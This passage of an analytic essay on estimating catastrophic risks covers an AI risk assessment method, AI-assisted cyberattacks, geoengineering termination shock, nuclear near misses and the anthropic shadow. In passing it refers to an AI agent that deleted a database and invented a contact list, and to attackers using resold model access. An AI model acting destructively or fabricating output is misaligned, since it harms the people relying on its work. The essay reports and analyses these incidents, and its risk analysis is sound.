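Wisakanto and colleagues tried to quantify AI risks with a method and a spreadsheet. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. In the more thorough versions of the method, they also consider these features in pairs and ask whether each combination creates a risk that neither feature has alone, which few other AI assessments do so directly. For each scenario, assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels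 of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten. The spreadsheet converts these two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate a likelihood, assessors break a scenario into steps, for example:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This resembles a reactor calculation, but the inputs are much less reliable. Some can come from tests, such as how often testers get past a safety filter. Many, especially those for the later steps that involve society, come from the assessors' judgement. If the three steps have probabilities of 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.01 to 0.1, the product lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². On the NRC's scale, that ranges from an ordinary precursor to one at ten times the threshold for "significant".

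| | Reactor precursor scores | STPA for AI | Risk assessment for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident considered | Core damage | Losses the analyst chooses | Many kinds of harm to society |
| Result | A probability | Scenarios and their causes | A risk level from 0 to 9 |
| Main basis | Failure records and a plant model | A diagram of who controls what | Tests and expert judgement |

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible and that nobody can properly validate them for events without precedent. They resolve disagreements by taking the highest estimate left after discussion, and report the highest risk level among the scenarios. This guards against complacency, but a longer search can only raise the score, so a system that assessors examined for a month may look more dangerous than one they examined for a day. The spreadsheet records how deep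 each assessment went, and readers should check that before comparing scores.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 is a good test of the argument about combinations, because the components were all known. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

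Japan's figures suggest how large the change may have been. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count does not separate those from the rest.

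So known elements coincided and did much more harm together, without producing a new kind of attack. Lower costs partly explain the greater harm. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time and each attempt costs £1,000, it pays only against victims worth more than £100,000. At £10 an attempt, it pays against any victim worth more than £1,000. Many small organisations had been protected by not being worth attacking, a safeguard they never wrote down. Persistence has a similar effect, since a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

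The evidence here counts against the fourth premise, that existing safeguards need not stop the combined effect. The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Even repeated attempts to exploit a flaw fail once the owner has repaired it. The attacks succeeded mostly because organisations had not applied protections they knew about, and installing updates would have helped them more than searching for unforeseen hazards.

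### Whether today's incidents predict larger ones

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal were well known beforehand, and that organisations did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They see the same conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". The AUC in the title is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two groups, but they argue that high test scores do not establish safety, because harm comes from the whole system of people, software and incentives.

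One of Kroll and colleagues' examples is an American healthcare model that chose patients for extra care, using past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The spending gap was known and the developers were worried about bias, but they did not foresee that the gap would combine with their choice of measure to bias the model. This fits awkwardly with the claim that people knew the hazards and ignored them. Kroll and colleagues also draw on Perrow's normal accident theory, in which designers fail to foresee the interaction that causes an accident. The two explanations can't both apply to the same people in the same accident.

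Some researchers want people to study existing AI systems rather than speculate about disasters from hypothetical future ones. If they are right about how organisations behave, today's incidents are useful predictors of later ones, because a company that ignores small failures now will probably ignore larger ones later, whatever model it is using.

Wisakanto and colleagues, by contrast, argue that past failures may not predict future risks when capabilities are changing fast, and that waiting for evidence leaves some risks unseen. They distinguish harm that a system causes by failing at its task from harm it causes by succeeding at something dangerous. The deleted database and the invented contact list were failures. Better models may make such failures rarer, but they could also be more useful to an attacker. If so, a falling number of incidents would be misleading, as BP's injury rate was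 at Texas City.

The disagreement is about which causes persist from one model to the next. A particular error may disappear with the next release, while practices such as rushing launches or leaving permissions unchecked can continue through several. Today's incidents may therefore be more useful for predicting which companies will have a serious accident than for predicting what the accident will be.

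Researchers could test whether minor incidents predict serious ones at AI companies by repeating Yorio and Moore's study of American mines. The companies would have to report both their minor incidents and the number of tasks their agents performed. Researchers would need the number of tasks because a company that runs ten times as many agents will tend to have more accidents of every size, even if its small accidents don't predict large ones.

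## Precursors of global catastrophe

Investigators can compare a crashed aircraft with thousands of similar ones. A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm to humanity worldwide, and there is only one world civilisation, so nobody can estimate failure rates from similar cases. No such catastrophe has run its full course in modern times, so nobody can work backwards from one to identify its precursors. Civilisation also has no single operator to collect reports, order repairs or shut the system down.

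The collapses of earlier societies are a partial guide to global catastrophe. Rapid climate change seems to have contributed to the collapse of the Maya, the Khmer and Old Kingdom Egypt. But societies elsewhere survived, and none of those that collapsed depended on worldwide trade. Researchers therefore have to construct a hypothetical accident sequence and then ask which parts of it already exist.

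### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes one such sequence. It starts with stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This might cost only a few billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out within about five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. They also leave the greenhouse gases in place, so if emissions continue, the particles hold back more warming every year.

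The scenario has four steps:

1. Greenhouse gases build up, and governments start injecting particles to keep temperatures stable.
2. A separate disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys their ability to continue.
3. The particles fall out. In simulations, temperatures then rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared.
4. The survivors of the disaster have to grow food while the climate changes around them.

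Survivors without fuel or fertiliser could probably farm by hand, as people did for most of history. Rapid warming would make this much harder, because crops that suited a region a few years earlier might fail. An intact society could forecast the change, breed or import other seeds, and move food between regions, but the survivors would have lost those abilities. Had there been no injections, they would face a warmer but slowly changing climate. The danger comes from the combination of the disaster and rapid warming, which makes it an emergent hazard. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, though they call their account of the survivors exploratory.

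The particles are a safeguard only as long as somebody can maintain them. Governments would have a strong incentive to continue the programme, but they could not do so if they had lost the equipment. If one country ran it, a local disaster could interrupt it, and other countries could take over. A programme run by a broad coalition would have survived both world wars, because major industrial countries came through each with their technology intact. The coalition's programme would therefore fail less often, but any failure would come when the whole world was already in a desperate state.

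If warming after solar geoengineering stopped ran at 2°C per decade, a one-year gap would add roughly 0.2°C, so survivors who restarted it quickly would avoid most of the warming. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable this "termination shock" would be.

Baum and colleagues reduce the decision to a comparison of two ways in which advanced civilisation could end for good:

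value of injecting = chance that climate change alone ends it − chance that a disaster ends it only because the injections stop

Suppose climate change alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe in the next century from which civilization never recovers. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a disaster large enough to stop the aerosol injections that cool the planet, and a 10 percent chance that the rapid warming then prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened. The risk with injections would be 2 in 1,000, double the risk without them. If spare equipment on several continents meant that only a quarter of such disasters stopped the injections, the risk would fall to 0.5 in 1,000, and injecting would be safer. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate the real ones.

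The rule counts only permanent destruction, so a government that followed it might accept enormous suffering from ordinary climate change rather than inject particles and run a very small risk of something worse. The paper acknowledges that this would be a hard choice. It also suggests that even research could be a mistake, because it would tempt later governments to take the risk. That conclusion is less convincing, since research might also show how to make an interruption of the injections less likely or less severe. The paper's other recommendations are easier to accept. They include spreading the equipment widely, injecting less, cutting emissions, and supporting communities that could feed themselves without outside help. Cutting emissions reduces the harm whether or not anyone injects particles.

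### Four accounts of the path to catastrophe

The double catastrophe is one scenario. Other researchers make more general claims about how global catastrophes develop.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe, one that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's potential, as a single decisive event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive AI catastrophe, caused by a sudden act of a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems, such as manipulation and surveillance, build up past a critical threshold.

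Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose each year adds 2 units of damage to a society's institutions, and people repair 10 percent of the existing damage. The total levels off at 20 units, so it never reaches a threshold of 30. If repair then slows to 5 percent a year, the total rises toward 40 and passes 30 after about 14 years, even though new harms are no more frequent. Evidence that societies usually recover between harms would count against Kasirzadeh's path, as would evidence that damage grows in proportion to the number of harms, with no threshold.

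In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this may be inevitable. He presents it as a possible case of Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which technological progress eventually makes the devastation of civilisation very likely by default. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* states more starkly that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

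That wording is hard to test, because any constant risk also approaches certainty over an indefinite period. The hypothesis's distinctive claim is that fragility rises. Evidence that shocks of a given size did less damage as technology advanced would count against it. But a defender could reply that networks that absorb small shocks well can still fail in a very large one, and nobody has data on shocks that large.

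Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the usual focus on a single dramatic hazard that could kill everyone. They want researchers to study vulnerability, meaning how easily a hazard harms a society, and exposure, meaning who and what is in its way. On this view, a moderate hazard can cause a catastrophe if it reaches a society that has weak defences and cannot get help from anywhere unaffected. The view would be much weaker if the size of the hazard explained nearly all the difference between good and bad outcomes. That may be true of some hazards, such as an asteroid large enough to be fatal however well people had organised themselves.

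The fourth account concerns "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue in *Global polycrisis* (2024) that a crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses to push a system out of equilibrium. Crises can then link up because systems share a stress, one crisis sets off another, or crises feed back on each other.

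Several crises at once are not enough to show that crises have become more entangled, because unrelated crises sometimes coincide by chance. If five global systems were each in crisis a fifth of the time, independently, at least three would be in crisis together about 6 percent of the time, or six years in a century. Supporters of the idea have to show that crises coincide more often than this, or trace how one caused another. Homer-Dixon acknowledges a backlash against the word "polycrisis" and replies that the idea can prompt research into how crises interact, which is a fair defence of the research but not evidence of greater entanglement.

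The four accounts emphasise different parts of the double catastrophe. Someone thinking about accumulation would watch the hidden warming build up, while someone applying Manheim's hypothesis would look at civilisation's dependence on a technology it can't safely stop. Liu and colleagues would look at whether survivors could feed themselves, and Lawrence and colleagues at how a pandemic becomes a climate crisis. These concerns are compatible, but the accounts disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. If fragility is an unavoidable result of technological development, better repair and larger food stores can only delay a collapse.

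### Estimating the risk of nuclear war from near misses

Nuclear war is the global risk with the best-documented near misses. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak evidence about the probability of nuclear war. If the risk had been a constant 1 percent a year, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for the past 81 years. If it had been 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 92 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though the higher risk is ten times as large.

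In 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, tried to learn more from the historical record by dividing the path to a war between Russia and the United States into steps, much as a nuclear engineer does when scoring a reactor precursor. He considered only wars that grow out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start such a crisis | 0.06 a year | Three past events |
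| The event becomes a crisis | 0.33 | The same events |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
| Its use leads to full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

Multiplying these values gives between 0.0002 and 0.005 wars a year, or a 2 to 39 percent chance of at least one war in a century. This range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the first two values. If one of only three observed events became a crisis, for example, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

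Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extend the approach to 14 scenarios. In six, a country deliberately strikes first after a war or crisis has escalated. In the other eight, a country wrongly believes that another has already attacked it, perhaps because of a false alarm, an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb. The total is:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that one leads to a launch)

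They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to calculate a probability. Doing so would have required guessing how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

Analysts could reasonably give a 1962 Soviet submarine incident a high score or a very low one, because accounts of it differ. American forces dropped depth charges to make the submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov did calm the commander down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

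The list of incidents is also uneven. It probably covers the United States better than other countries, because American records are more open, and it probably misses many incidents related to nuclear terrorism. Adding up scores for the incidents would risk double counting, as it does for reactor precursors, because several of the best-known incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis.

Confluence makes the calculation harder still. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett point out that some false alarms are more common in a crisis, when leaders are also more likely to believe them. Suppose the world is calm 99 percent of the time, with serious false alarms occurring at a rate of one a year and each having a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to war. In the remaining 1 percent, alarms are ten times as frequent, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war. The overall risk is then about 1 in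 1,000 a year, nearly all of it from the crises. Multiplying the average alarm rate by the average chance that an alarm leads to war, both averaged over time, would give about an eighth of that.

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) uses Bayesian statistics to put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year if spread evenly. The absence of a war is only mild evidence against this estimate, but the estimate depends on disputed judgements about near misses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, notes that forecasters would need many uses of nuclear weapons and near misses to check their accuracy, and history offers only a handful of relevant crises.

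It is also unclear which safeguard prevented nuclear war. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that belief in deterrence is not the only plausible explanation, because individuals have several times averted disaster, often by disobeying protocol. If these individual decisions helped prevent war, a faster or more automated launch procedure could remove a protection that nobody designed, without anyone noticing.

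Comparing scenarios may be more useful than estimating the total risk. The Open Nuclear Network (2026) examined how different events would change the risk of nuclear escalation involving the United States. It found that clashes in the South China Sea carry the highest near-term risk of conventional conflict, but raise the nuclear risk relatively little because they have weaker links to American security guarantees. A diplomat can use such a ranking even if the probabilities are all too high or too low, although, like an estimate of total risk, nobody can check it against past wars.

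### The anthropic shadow

Even a complete historical record could mislead people about disasters that would have killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records understate such risks, because only survivors can read them. If P is the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q is the chance that people survive it, the share of surviving worlds with the catastrophe in their past is:

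PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 100 of the other 1,000. Only 9 percent of the 1,100 planets with anyone left to study the past would have had an eruption, so the true risk is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' history suggests.

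The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should not multiply their estimates by 5.5, because survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. In a larger example, a million violent planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and a million quiet planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. As before, people survive an eruption 10 percent of the time.

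| After ten periods | Violent planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited | 2,500 | 426,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | 980 | 38,600 |

Someone whose records show one eruption in ten periods is almost 40 times as likely to live on a quiet planet as on a violent one. For them, the obvious estimate of one eruption in ten periods is close to the truth.

The dispute is about whether survivors should count their own survival as evidence of which type of planet they live on. If they ignore it and ask only how common a single eruption is among inhabited planets of each type, they find 39 percent for violent planets and 9 percent for quiet ones. One eruption then seems to favour the violent type by about four to one. Ćirković and colleagues' warning depends on leaving out the evidence from survival.

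Thomas defends treating survival as evidence by imagining a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen Earth's inhabitants die out, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence. People on Earth know the same facts about Earth's history, and Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate. He admits that this depends partly on how people should treat the fact of their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, also concludes that the ordinary approach is probably sound, but acknowledges that the many people who accept the anthropic shadow may have seen something it missed.

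Thomas has the better argument, but the dispute matters less in practice than the debate suggests. For asteroids, astronomers can also count the objects in space, which doesn't depend on anyone having survived an impact. For nuclear war, the correction would be small even if the anthropic shadow were real. If there were a 90 percent chance that people able to study the past would survive such a war, the true rate would be at most 11 percent higher than the historical frequency. Disagreement about near misses changes the estimate far more.

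Humanity has survived volcanoes and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, but that record is almost no evidence that it will survive new technologies such as engineered diseases, which have existed for only a tiny part of that time.

### Adaptation, offsetting shocks and defence in depth

Adaptation may limit how much the interaction between disasters adds to the danger. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra allow that survivors of a double catastrophe might learn from it and build a stronger civilisation. The world also recovered from two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918, but in those cases there were always undamaged countries that could send food, money and equipment. These recoveries are therefore much better evidence about regional disasters than about one that leaves no region able to help. Adaptation also takes time, so the speed of warming matters greatly in the scenario.

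Shocks can also offset each other. If aerosol injection ended during a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would cool the planet while the loss of aerosols warmed it. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra expect only partial relief, because the smoke would arrive quickly and then clear. Survivors might face sudden cold followed by rapid warming, which could be even harder for farmers than warming alone.

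Interactions between disasters can change the risk even if helpful and harmful ones are equally common. Suppose two disasters each remove 10 percent of the world's food, and mass starvation begins at a loss of 22 percent. If the losses add up, the total is 20 percent and mass starvation is avoided. If an interaction is equally likely to add or subtract 5 points, the loss is either 15 or 25 percent, and there is a 50 percent chance of mass starvation. With a threshold of 18 percent, the same interaction would reduce the chance of mass starvation from 100 to 50 percent. A sceptic who relies on shocks offsetting each other therefore needs to know how close the world is to the threshold.

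The most damaging objection is that if anything may combine with anything, the argument doesn't help a government decide what to do first. There are far too many combinations to examine, and someone can invent a frightening story for most of them. This objection works well against the general versions of the fragile world hypothesis and polycrisis, but less well against the double catastrophe, a scenario with named components, an explanation of how they interact, and identified conditions that would make the danger small.

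One approach is to narrow the list of hazards to those that could escalate into global catastrophes. *What could go wrong?*, a review of hazard lists, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster risk office that did this using published research and expert surveys. Like every such list, the result depends on what the experts can imagine.

Another reply is to protect against the later stages that many disasters share. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford, applied the engineering idea of defence in depth to human extinction. They describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is the product of three failures:

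P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails)

Halving any one of these halves the total, so a government can start with whichever layer is cheapest to improve. Many combinations of hazards would threaten the food supply, and a government can recognise this without ranking them all. Food stores and self-sufficient farming communities would help against a pandemic, a nuclear war or a combination nobody has described. They would not help against disasters that killed people directly wherever they were, so prevention matters most for those.

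The failure of one layer can also make the others more likely to fail. If each fails one time in ten, independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. But the collapse that stops aerosol injection also destroys the forecasts and trade that survivors would need. If the failure of prevention raises the chance that each later layer fails to one in two, all three fail one time in 40. A seed bank that needs grid electricity, or a food reserve that only a working government can distribute, could fail in the disaster it is meant for.
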